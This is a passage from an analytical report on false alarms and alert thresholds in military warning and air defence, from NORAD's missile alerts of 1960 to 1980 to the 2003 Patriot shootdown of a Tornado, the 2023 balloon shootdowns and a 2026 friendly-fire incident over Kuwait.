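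SAC also had its own rule, outside the ladder, which Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980). In the 1950s and 1960s SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. By 1980 it kept them on the ground and relied on warning to get them off in time, so it had to raise their alert level on any sign of missiles, however unlikely. Starting the engines needlessly does little harm and can be reversed, while losing the bombers would do great and permanent harm. A commander who would accept a million needless engine starts to save the bomber force once should start the engines at any probability of attack above one in a million.

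Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Early Warning* (2026) summarises the current US instruction on missile warning, which covers allies as well as American forces. For regional conflicts, the instruction includes a doctrine of "assured" warning, which still accepts possible false warnings in exchange for time to alert people.

### Waiting for a second sensor

The system used satellites to detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, then ground radars to track the missile itself. Hart and Goldwater describe this combination as a fundamental design feature and an important check on ambiguous data. It works like the "both" fusion rule, which suits satellites and radar because few harmless things can trigger both. For example, sunlight on a cloud may register as heat on a satellite but leaves no radar track.

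This rule reduces the time left to respond. A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, put the warning from the northern radars at about 15 minutes and from satellites at perhaps 27. Waiting for the radars to confirm the satellites therefore used up about 12 of those 27 minutes. SAC had built its ground alert around the 15 minutes that radar alone could give, so a bomber commander who waited for radar had no time to spare. Against missiles from submarines near the coast, the radars of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes of warning.

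In practice officers insisted on a second source only before the most senior calls. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the West Coast reported, with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, described the threat assessment conference that followed. The Pentagon's duty officer considered a further call, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

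A high-confidence report from one sensor was enough to convene the second conference, but not to prompt the next call. Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Two days later, Odom wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that the cause was still unknown and that a falling Soviet space object looked less and less probable. A year later, Hart and Goldwater attributed the warning to a falling rocket body without expressing doubt.

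The alarm of 15 March 1980 (the evening of the 14th in Washington) best illustrates a real threshold problem. Soviet submarines had actually launched missiles near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Early in a missile's flight, a warning system can only estimate a "fan" of places where it might land, and one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the officers ended the conference after five minutes, once they could see that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Strategic Air Command had raised its readiness two minutes before the conference began. Odom thought the officers might have avoided the conference but had been prudent to call it. Both views are reasonable, because the evidence was ambiguous at first and became clear five minutes later.

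### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the missile warning system at Thule, Greenland, mistook echoes from the moon for missiles. Thule was the first of the northern radar sites and had begun initial operation only days before. Only its scanning radars were working, and NORAD had no second sensor to check the warning against. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* recounts that the plans for the site had included tracking radars to reduce false alarms, but a spending limit postponed them. Builders started the first one that month and finished it in July 1961.

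Wainstein and colleagues describe an undramatic evening in which the computers predicted no impact points and both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. Engineers then improved the filters that reject unwanted echoes. In 2023, NORAD loosened the same kind of filter to detect slow objects such as balloons.

Later accounts are more dramatic. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says the signals indicated an attack with 99.9% certainty. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes dozens of missiles and NORAD at its maximum alert level, and an older account in Time reports more than a hundred objects. If the 99.9% figure is right, it can't have been a calibrated probability. A calibrated system would be wrong once in a thousand alarms at that level, and a radar in its first week had produced far too few alarms to check this.

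In a popular version of the story, NORAD's commander was in flight and could not be reached, so the decision fell to his deputy, Air Marshal Roy Slemon of the Royal Canadian Air Force. Slemon asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was, learned that he was in New York, and stopped the alarm. His reasoning was sound, since an attack was much less likely while Khrushchev was in the target area. If the story is true, it would be the clearest case of a Canadian officer judging a warning on behalf of both countries.

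The official records don't confirm that Slemon was in charge. Wainstein and colleagues name no officer, and Time credits "the NORAD commander". Slemon was the deputy, so the story is possible. But the popular version places the flashing warning lights in NORAD's bunker at Cheyenne Mountain, which became operational only in 1966, according to GAO.

### A simulated attack on 9 November 1979

According to Brown's explanation, relayed in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), the next major alarm began when a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning system and appeared on the displays as real. The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed. The allies thus received a finished alarm and at first could not tell that it came from a test.

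NORAD's staff couldn't immediately tell that the data was false, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed a problem within a minute because they also received data directly from some of the sensors. NORAD's display showed over 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars detected none and the satellites, which were working normally, detected no launches. The officers judged the attack false in under six minutes, according to Brown. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's formal assessment.

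By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though without the President aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert. But Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any increase in the alert of nuclear forces. Brown had an interest in reassuring the President, but he was also much closer to the event than Kimball.

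The Archive also retells a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later became Defense Secretary. Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Odom's third call came about a minute before Brzezinski planned to ring Carter, and it brought the news that no other sensors had seen a launch. The Archive dates these calls to 9 November, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. Whichever date is right, Brzezinski waited for a second source when a president would have had only three to seven minutes to decide.

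The incident also caused problems abroad. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote privately to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". U.S. officials were then trying to persuade European allies to accept new nuclear missiles and worried that Moscow would use the alarm to cast doubt on American control. In the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), officials told NATO members that all commands had identified the data as false in less than six minutes. The cable also wrongly said that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert. The allies had no independent record to check this claim against, and the political scientist Scott Sagan later found the error.

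Nobody fully explained the failure. General Hartinger, NORAD's commander, reported in March 1980 that engineers couldn't reproduce it and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it. He also reported strict new safeguards. But according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980), test data had again entered the system as real on 5 and 6 March, both times while a general was supervising the test.

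### A faulty chip in June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a chip in the equipment that prepared them began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the alternate command post's showed 9,000. NORAD began to investigate, but nobody took any other action.

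The chip failed again in the early hours of 3 June. The times below come from *False Missile Alert* (1980), a U.S. Department of Defense memo that Brown sent to Carter, and Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles and, seconds later, 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders its bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
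| 6 | SAC's display, which had cleared, shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 24 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

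NORAD's own screens never showed any missiles, because they received their data by another route. When SAC telephoned in the first minutes, NORAD's officers said their sensors had detected no launch. SAC started the engines anyway. Brown noted that SAC takes this step even when it knows the data is ambiguous.

All four command posts were convinced the data was wrong, and according to Hart and Goldwater the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the Pacific Command's procedures required it to launch its aircraft whenever such a conference was called, whatever the evidence, so it put a plane in the air for several hours. The president's emergency aircraft, outside Washington, taxied into position but didn't take off. NORAD, which had launched ten fighters in November, launched none.

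The same fault produced four different responses within half an hour, two of them from commands that had no false missiles on their own screens. Different thresholds explain only part of this, because the chip inserted its 2s at random and the command posts saw different numbers. That randomness helped the officers doubt the warning. A real attack would look much the same from Nebraska and from the Pentagon, and it wouldn't jump from 2 missiles to 200, vanish and return as 2,020 of another type.

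SAC could check part of what it saw against direct data, because the satellites and the newest radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data to all four command posts. For data from the northern radars, it depended on NORAD. Wainstein and colleagues record that in 1960 SAC had plans to receive warnings of land-based missiles directly from those radars, but Air Force headquarters rejected them. Twenty years later, when NORAD's channel wrongly showed that these radars had detected 2,020 missiles, SAC had no direct feed from them to check.

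After the alarm of 3 June, NORAD returned its computers to that day's configuration to try to reproduce the error, which recurred on 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate command center's showed 2,020. SAC again started engines within about two minutes and took 17 minutes to end its alert. The Pentagon's officers called a missile display conference and closed it about two minutes later. GAO lists this alarm as a fifth threat assessment conference, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House paper written the same day, reports that the officers kept it below that level. The 3 June alarm had apparently made the Pentagon's officers more sceptical of the display, while SAC's procedure did not allow its officers to take that experience into account.

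### Which fixes moved a threshold

In August Brown gave Carter a fuller diagnosis in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980). The chip had failed, the software had too few checks to catch the errors, and NORAD's crew couldn't see what they were sending to others. Fixing any one of these problems beforehand would have prevented the alerts or ended them sooner. The physical cause of the chip's failure was still unknown, and the system contained 552 circuit boards of broadly similar design.

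Most of the repairs left every threshold alone:

- NORAD changed the line-checking message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning with the numbers left at zero.
- Engineers added stronger error-detecting codes, and an alarm that sounds at NORAD whenever a warning goes out.
- NORAD's commander took over the release of all outgoing warnings.
- The Air Force built a separate test centre for $16 million. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the November alarm, and its superiors had refused for lack of money.

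SAC's new rule did change the threshold for alerting its bombers. Its duty officer had previously alerted them on any indication of attack. As Budura describes the new procedure, SAC would wait for either NORAD's stated confidence in the warning, apparently medium or high, or direct data from the satellites or the submarine-missile radars. This was stricter than the rule Brown had defended to Carter in June. It would have prevented both alerts, but in a real attack it would delay the bomber alert by seconds or minutes.

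Brown also told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause a real one to be ignored. Hart and Goldwater worried that an enemy might exploit the confusion. They praised the crews for recognising bad data, but asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. They also recommended keeping the officers who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those who respond to it. In statistical terms, NORAD would estimate the probability of an attack, and each command would apply its own cost ratio to that estimate.

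### A Soviet satellite and a Norwegian rocket

The two best-known later alarms arose in one country's system. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. UPI (2019) attributes the alarm to sun glare on clouds. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the designers had tried to prevent this by having the satellites look across the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and light reflected from clouds would have to pass through more air. This angle made the system better at telling missiles from reflections, but an unlucky alignment of the sun, clouds and satellite still caused a false alarm.

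In January 1995 Russian radar detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights, and its track resembled that of a submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice didn't reach the radar crew. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, a higher level than any NORAD alarm reached in 1979 and 1980. The fault lay in the missing notice, not in the radar or its threshold. Had the crew known about the launch, they would have considered an attack much less likely before they looked at the screen.

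### What the record leaves out

Few of these alarms were caused by a badly set threshold. Classifiers misidentified the moon and sunlit clouds as missiles, and probably also whatever crossed the Oregon radar. The false missiles of November 1979 and June 1980 did not come from sensors. A fault of this kind can put 2,000 missiles on a screen, which gives the alarm the highest possible score, so no threshold would stop it. NORAD's spokesmen estimated that computers or communications equipment transmitted false information two or three times a year. If faults put a convincing mass attack on a screen twice a year, and a real one came once a century, only about one such screen in 200 would be real, however high the threshold. Raising the threshold would only have made the system miss smaller attacks.

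Officials were reassured that people caught every error. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alarms brought the country nowhere near nuclear war. Sagan is less confident because all of these alarms came at fairly calm moments. If the false data had arrived during a crisis, or alongside a real Soviet missile test, the officers might have been more willing to believe it. Bayes' theorem supports Sagan, since a display that a crew can rightly dismiss in a calm month can justify action in a crisis.

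The absence of attacks from 1960 to 1995 is also limited evidence about the base rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, 35 years without an attack are compatible with a true average of up to one every 12 years. That average would mean little, because the danger was far greater in some weeks than in others.

Part of the hit rate can still be measured, because the Soviet Union launched 50 to 60 test missiles a year and the warning sensors either detected each one or missed it. Wainstein and colleagues report that in 1966 and 1967 an American radio system for spotting missiles beyond the horizon detected 198 of 210 Soviet test launches, or 94%. But that figure covers only launches, mostly of single missiles on familiar test routes. No test measured how often the officers on the telephone would have recognised an attack in time, and a government planning an attack would have tried to make it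 look different from the tests.

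## Allied incidents from 2003 to 2026

Nobody fired a weapon during any of the false missile warnings between 1960 and 1995, but forces working with allies did fire in three later incidents. An American missile battery killed two British airmen in 2003, the US Air Force shot down three probably harmless objects off Alaska, over Canada's Yukon territory and over Lake Huron in 2023, and Kuwaiti forces destroyed three American fighters in 2026. The important questions in each case are who had set the threat criterion, which allies knew about it, who was harmed by the mistake, and what changed afterwards. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these incidents, because the public hears about the aircraft that a battery shoots down but not about the thousands it correctly leaves alone.

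### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Army crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The crew was operating Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. The missile hit the Tornado at about 17,900 feet, just after the pilot began to descend, and killed both men on board. The main public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry.

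The American Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar signals, so a Patriot battery, which can't work without its radar, is an obvious target. The crew sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The track had now met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

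Patriot's computer had identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile by comparing its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, with stored criteria. The Board found these criteria "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado fitted them as it descended towards its base. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

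Raising a classifier's threshold makes it miss some real threats, but removing the missiles that Iraq didn't own from the Patriot's criteria causes no extra misses, provided that the intelligence about Iraq's arsenal is right. It also stops the computer from mislabelling friendly aircraft that happen to fly like one of those missiles. A weapon the enemy doesn't have has a base rate of zero, so even a close resemblance to it shouldn't raise an alarm. The US Army's generic criteria covered the same missiles in every theatre, whether or not the enemy there had them, presumably because the Army sends Patriot units all over the world and can be wrong about what an enemy has bought.

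How much the broad criteria mattered depends on how often IFF equipment fails. Suppose, using invented figures, that coalition aircraft fly home past a battery 10,000 times during a war, that IFF fails on one flight in 200, and that one homeward path in ten fits the broad criteria. On average, five friendly aircraft would then be labelled as anti-radiation missiles. If the enemy also fired one real anti-radiation missile at the battery, only one in six tracks with that label would be a missile. If tighter criteria fitted only one homeward path in 200, the expected number of mislabelled friendly aircraft would fall to 0.25, and about four labels in five would be right. The crew would see the same symbol on the screen in both cases, with no indication of which criteria had produced it.

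Even when only one missile label in six is right, a crew could reasonably fire if they considered a missed missile more than five times as bad as a destroyed friendly aircraft. Most people under attack probably would. The American soldiers who had to decide would have suffered from a miss, but the false alarm killed two British airmen who had no part in the decision.

The broad criteria were one of eight contributing factors, which the Board didn't rank. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

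| Contributory factor | What the Board found |
|---|---|
| Patriot's criteria | Too broad, so that the Tornado's descent matched them |
| Rules of engagement | Not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft with the wrong label |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training did not focus on spotting false alarms |
| Battery working alone | Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace |
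| Battery's IFF | The encrypted mode worked, but the battery lacked the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used |
| Tornado's IFF | Faulty, and its crew didn't know |
| Routes and airspace control | The published route home took no account of where the Patriot batteries were |
| Instructions to aircrew | Misleading about flying without IFF |

The faulty IFF is the strongest candidate for the decisive cause, because the Board concluded that a reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented both the label and the shot. That mode had passed a ground crew test before the engines started, and a British anti-aircraft unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault. The Board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any challenge during the flight. The most likely explanation was a failed power supply, and some power failures did not trigger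 a cockpit warning. The airmen therefore had no reason to use the procedures for an aircraft without IFF. The battery's computer treated the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile, although friendly equipment can also fail. In Ralston's invented figures, no reply made an aircraft only 2.25 times as likely to be hostile.

Other changes might have saved the aircraft even with its IFF broken. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The Board also thought that a crew with a fuller view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. The crew could contact battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links. The battery's lack of unencrypted IFF codes seems to have mattered less. The codes would have made no difference if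 a power failure had completely disabled the Tornado's IFF, and the Board said only that their absence made the accident more likely.

The accident probably would not have happened without broad criteria, but the IFF also had to fail and the crew had to fire within the minute, so it would be unfair to blame the criteria alone. The danger also extended beyond one poorly equipped battery. Another Patriot shot down a US Navy jet the same year and killed its pilot, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026).

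For British aircrew the criteria were an embedded threshold, because sharing a headquarters with the US Army did not ensure that the RAF knew the settings of the equipment on the ground. A senior British officer commanded the national contingent at coalition headquarters in Qatar, and an RAF officer served on the American commander's team at the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia. That centre had tactical control of all air defence, but the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the US Army's batteries, and this battery was working on its own. Whoever planned the route home had not allowed for the batteries' positions or the likely reach of their missiles, and probably did not ask how a Patriot computer would classify an aircraft flying it.

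After the accident the two countries cooperated closely. The US Army ran its own investigation in parallel, and the RAF Board credited American help for much of what it learned. The changes Britain could then make were mostly to its own equipment and procedures. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure set off the cockpit warning. The Board asked for research into why the equipment failed and for closer coordination over airspace.

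The Ministry of Defence published eight recommendations, none of them for new criteria in Patriot's computer. The Board could only send its full report to the American investigators and ask British liaison officers at US Central Command to follow up on what the Americans did. The ministry didn't report whether the US Army narrowed the criteria.

### NORAD's speed filters

In February 2023, NORAD changed a radar setting that affects what both the United States and Canada see, and within days both governments were dealing with the results.

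Radars pick up much more than aircraft, so somebody has to decide what to filter out before operators see the data. General Glen VanHerck, the American who then commanded NORAD, told reporters in the Department of Defense's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023) that radars filter by speed, using settings called velocity gates, and can also filter by altitude. A radar that showed everything from zero speed upwards would display far more clutter. Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian general and former NORAD director of operations, told Nawaz, Sagalyn and colleagues in *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects* that unfiltered data can overwhelm operators. He gave 80 knots, about 150 kilometres an hour, as an example of a cutoff. That setting would exclude very little that mattered to people looking for bombers and cruise missiles.

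A speed filter would exclude most things that drift with the wind. It removes slow objects before anyone classifies them, so they never get a score, and lowering the alarm threshold would not bring them back. NORAD could therefore have a low alarm threshold and still miss almost all balloons.

John Kirby, the White House national security spokesman, said that Chinese surveillance balloons had operated undetected during the previous administration. VanHerck said that NORAD had later reconstructed earlier high-altitude balloon flights. NORAD's crews now had proof that their filters had let real intruders through.

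A much more visible balloon led NORAD to change the setting. It crossed Alaska, Canada and the continental United States carrying a payload about the size of three school buses, and American forces shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February 2023. VanHerck said that the balloon's slowness alerted NORAD to the problem and that the command then adjusted some of its gates. Reporters asked why it hadn't done so earlier, since the administration had briefed Congress on Chinese balloons the previous August. VanHerck answered that NORAD had seen no need. Melissa Dalton, a Pentagon official at the same briefing, added that officials had pieced together much of that intelligence only in retrospect, and that no earlier balloon had crossed the whole country.

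Glesby (2023), in *NORAD's Aerospace Warning Mission*, asked whether the new filter setting reflected a change in risk analysis and, if so, what had prompted it. The officials' answers suggest that they had raised their estimate of how common balloons were, rather than become more concerned about each one. That is a sound reason to loosen a filter. It is less reassuring that the command had known about the balloons for six months but acted only after the public had watched one cross the continent.

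More objects then appeared. Dalton said closer scrutiny and enhanced radar might "at least partly" explain the increase, and VanHerck also mentioned that crews were on heightened alert. Because the filter changed at the same time as people started looking harder, nobody can say how many of the extra tracks came from each.

Most slow objects are harmless. Paul Fetkowitz, whose company supplied weather balloons to the US government, told Nawaz and colleagues that some 300 balloons are over the United States on any given day, or about 110,000 a year. If the loosened filter passed just one in a hundred of them to NORAD, and one foreign spy balloon crossed each year, NORAD would see about 1,100 harmless tracks for every spy balloon. Further evidence could reduce that number. Clancy pointed out that most weather balloons fly within aviation rules and soon come down, so an unannounced object that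 drifts for days is already unusual. Even so, any command that loosens such a filter needs a good way to separate threats from harmless objects.

The US Air Force shot down three objects in three days:

| Date | Place | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Off northern Alaska | about 40,000 feet |
| 11 February | Yukon, Canada | about 40,000 feet |
| 12 February | Lake Huron | about 20,000 feet |

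VanHerck and Dalton described the new gates as a military adjustment, but the decision to shoot went to political leaders. VanHerck had authority to order a shot immediately if an object committed a hostile act, such as firing a missile, or showed hostile intent, such as manoeuvring into a position to attack. None of the three objects did either, and in that situation the commander has to put the case to the US government, and in some cases to Canada's as well. President Joe Biden ordered the shots on the recommendation of the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and VanHerck. In the Yukon case Biden also spoke with Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau. Glesby writes that this was the first publicly known time that the two countries' leaders had authorised such action.

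The leaders controlled every shot, but their commanders chose a radar setting that affected how many unknown objects the leaders had to consider. Nothing improper happened, and no president could approve every radar setting. An ally that wants a say over what a joint command shoots at should probably also ask about its filters, since decisions about those are much less politically visible.

The evidence behind such a decision can be weak, as it was for the Lake Huron object. NORAD first picked up a track over Canada, about 70 miles north of the border, on the afternoon of 11 February. VanHerck sent F-15s from Portland, Oregon, but they arrived shortly before dark and found nothing. The area lacked the data link that lets ground radars guide a fighter's sensors to an object. Radar operators then lost the track. Civil aviation radar had never detected it, and NORAD called it an anomaly.

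Overnight an intermittent track appeared further east and approached Wisconsin. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object but had not confirmed this. Fighters from Wisconsin met it, and Canada sent two F-18s and a tanker in support. Biden ordered it shot down, and a heat-seeking missile brought it down about 15 nautical miles off Michigan's Upper Peninsula, probably on the Canadian side of the lake. VanHerck judged, both before and after the shootdown, that the object posed no military threat.

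Officials had checked all three objects in the same way, and Kirby said that none posed a physical threat to people on the ground, sent signals, manoeuvred or carried a person. He said they were shot down anyway because they were drifting at heights where they might endanger airliners, which usually cross the continent at around 30,000 feet, and because nobody could rule out that they were spying.

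Under the rule for the best threshold, weak evidence can be enough to justify shooting down an uncrewed object over ice or open water. A false alarm there wastes a missile and perhaps destroys somebody's research equipment, so a government can reasonably act on a small chance that the object is a spy balloon. The Patriot crew's mistake killed two people, which is a reason to require much stronger evidence before firing at a track that might be an aircraft.

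Officials had known exactly what the large Chinese balloon was, but they let it cross the country and shot it down only over the sea. A reporter at the Pentagon briefing found this hard to reconcile with the quick decisions about unidentified objects. Dalton replied that the big balloon flew too high to endanger airliners, and that forces had waited until it was over water because it was so large. The decision to shoot therefore depended more on the harm that shooting or waiting could cause than on the probability that the object was hostile.

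The safety argument also makes it harder to say whether the shots were errors. If the objects endangered airliners, shooting them down was not a false alarm, whoever owned them, but if the real worry was espionage, all three shots were probably false alarms. On 13 February Fetkowitz thought the objects were publicly or privately funded research devices. Clancy thought this was possible but doubted it, because NORAD had tracked some of the objects for days, and Clancy thought that looked more like intelligence gathering. Glesby records that on 16 February Biden said the latest intelligence did not tie the three objects to surveillance by a hostile state. Biden's statement is the better-informed judgement, and research or private balloons remain the most likely explanation.

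Canada shared in both the decisions and the consequences. One object fell in the Yukon and another probably in Canadian waters, and Canadian police and special forces led the search on the Canadian side of the border. The two governments did not always describe the events in the same way. Trudeau said on 13 February that there was some sort of pattern to the objects. When reporters at the White House asked Kirby about this, he said he had not heard the remark and guessed that Trudeau meant the prevailing winds.

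The only concrete change was the looser filter, which made NORAD much better at finding slow objects. Biden ordered officials from several departments to study how the United States should detect, analyse and deal with unidentified objects, but neither the US nor the Canadian government announced a criterion for shooting one down. Dalton said decisions were made case by case, and Kirby said the president would act when, on military advice, the safety of the American people warranted it.

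### Three American fighters over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, three days into an American campaign against Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced the same day that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. All six crew members ejected safely, Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and Central Command said the cause was under investigation.

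Early accounts blamed missile batteries on the ground. Within two days, The Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 fighter had launched three missiles at the American aircraft, soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. It cited three people familiar with the initial reports. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) adds that Air & Space Forces Magazine had a similar report from its own sources, and that Central Command declined to comment on either. The press accounts don't really conflict with the official statement's reference to "air defences", because a country's fighters are part of its air defences.

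The physical evidence also favours the explanation that a fighter shot the aircraft down. Video shows one F-15E flying straight and level until something explodes against it, as if its crew had no warning. The F-15E can warn its crew that a radar is guiding a missile towards them, but it has no sensor for heat-seeking missiles, which the F/A-18 can carry. The explosion also looked small, and the F/A-18's heat-seeking missile has a warhead of about 9 kilograms, half the weight of the lightest warhead on its radar-guided missiles. The defence news site TWZ (2026) adds that the survival of every crew member from the three lost aircraft suggests small missiles fired from behind. None of this is proof, and the defence publisher Janes described the account of the single Kuwaiti fighter as uncorroborated.

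Later sources haven't settled the matter. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026, updated 5 October) lists the three aircraft as destroyed by friendly fire and gives no cause. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) explains that the service's analysts work from open sources and have no access to classified damage assessments. A September report by the Pentagon's inspector general assessed equipment losses from April to June, after this incident. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that analysts of the images think a Kuwaiti F/A-18 hit at least one of the jets, but that public information still doesn't fully explain the misidentification.

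Nobody has shown that an automated threshold caused the loss, though some commentators quickly suggested it. Three days after the incident, New Lines Magazine published an article under a headline about the peril of AI systems, and wrote that the general consensus blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot battery. The article offered no evidence of a software fault. It also acknowledged a difficulty with the theory, which is that Kuwait's Patriots are there mainly to stop Iranian ballistic missiles, and these look nothing like an F-15 on a sensor. The theory does have a precedent, because a Patriot in Kuwait mistook an allied Tornado for a missile in 2003. But if a pilot fired the missiles, the more urgent questions are what that pilot saw, what ground controllers had told the pilot, and what the Kuwaiti rules of engagement required.

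Wrong IFF codes or an IFF malfunction could explain why three friendly aircraft seemed not to reply. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, and the F/A-18 automatically challenges what its radar detects. Three separate failures are very unlikely: at the rate in the invented Patriot example, one flight in 200, all three aircraft would fail independently about once in eight million. If IFF was involved, a shared cause is far more probable, such as a fault in the Kuwaiti equipment or a mismatch of codes between the two air forces. In that case, the lack of a reply from the second and third jets would have added almost nothing to the evidence from the first.

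Missing replies should not have been enough in any case. The Aviationist notes that Western forces normally require a pilot to identify an aircraft by eye if other means fail, and that the Kuwaiti pilot presumably knew American aircraft were helping to defend the area. But circumstances that morning made a mistake easier. According to Janes, Iranian pilots claim that they flew in at very low level to bomb Camp Buehring, in northern Kuwait, and confused the Kuwaitis so badly that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down American jets. The Iranian pilots have an obvious interest in saying so, but Central Command confirmed attacks by Iranian aircraft. A pilot who knew enemy aircraft were nearby had good reason to accept weaker evidence that an aircraft was hostile, but also good reason to demand stronger evidence because many American aircraft were in the same sky.

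A threshold could still turn out to matter if a ground radar or shared network sent the pilot a track that a person or program had already labelled hostile. That would make it an allied threshold problem much like the Tornado's. An investigation could check this from the IFF challenges, the labels on the pilot's display and the radio traffic with controllers. Neither government has released these records, so it isn't publicly known who set the criterion the pilot used, whether American crews knew it, or whether anyone has changed it since.

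The United States lost three aircraft worth nearly a quarter of a billion dollars, by New Lines Magazine's estimate. In 2003, an American criterion had led to the loss of a British aircraft and its crew, also in Kuwaiti airspace. This time a partner made the mistake. The United States had supplied its fighters and much of its training, but that did not give American commanders control over when its pilots fired.

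A country's forces can also fire on their own aircraft by mistake. In December 2024 a US Navy ship in the Red Sea shot down an American F/A-18 after mistaking it for a missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz because of what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Both incidents involved only American forces, so a gap between two governments' thresholds can't have caused them. Such a gap may also turn out not to have caused what happened over Kuwait.

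## Standards and agreements that say who decides

After the Tornado accident, British officials could ask what the US Army would do about Patriot's criteria but had no say in the decision. Several documents might give an ally more influence, including a NATO standard on identifying aircraft and the nuclear test ban treaty. Most of them specify what one country sends another and leave each country to set its own threshold.

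### How NATO's identification standard works

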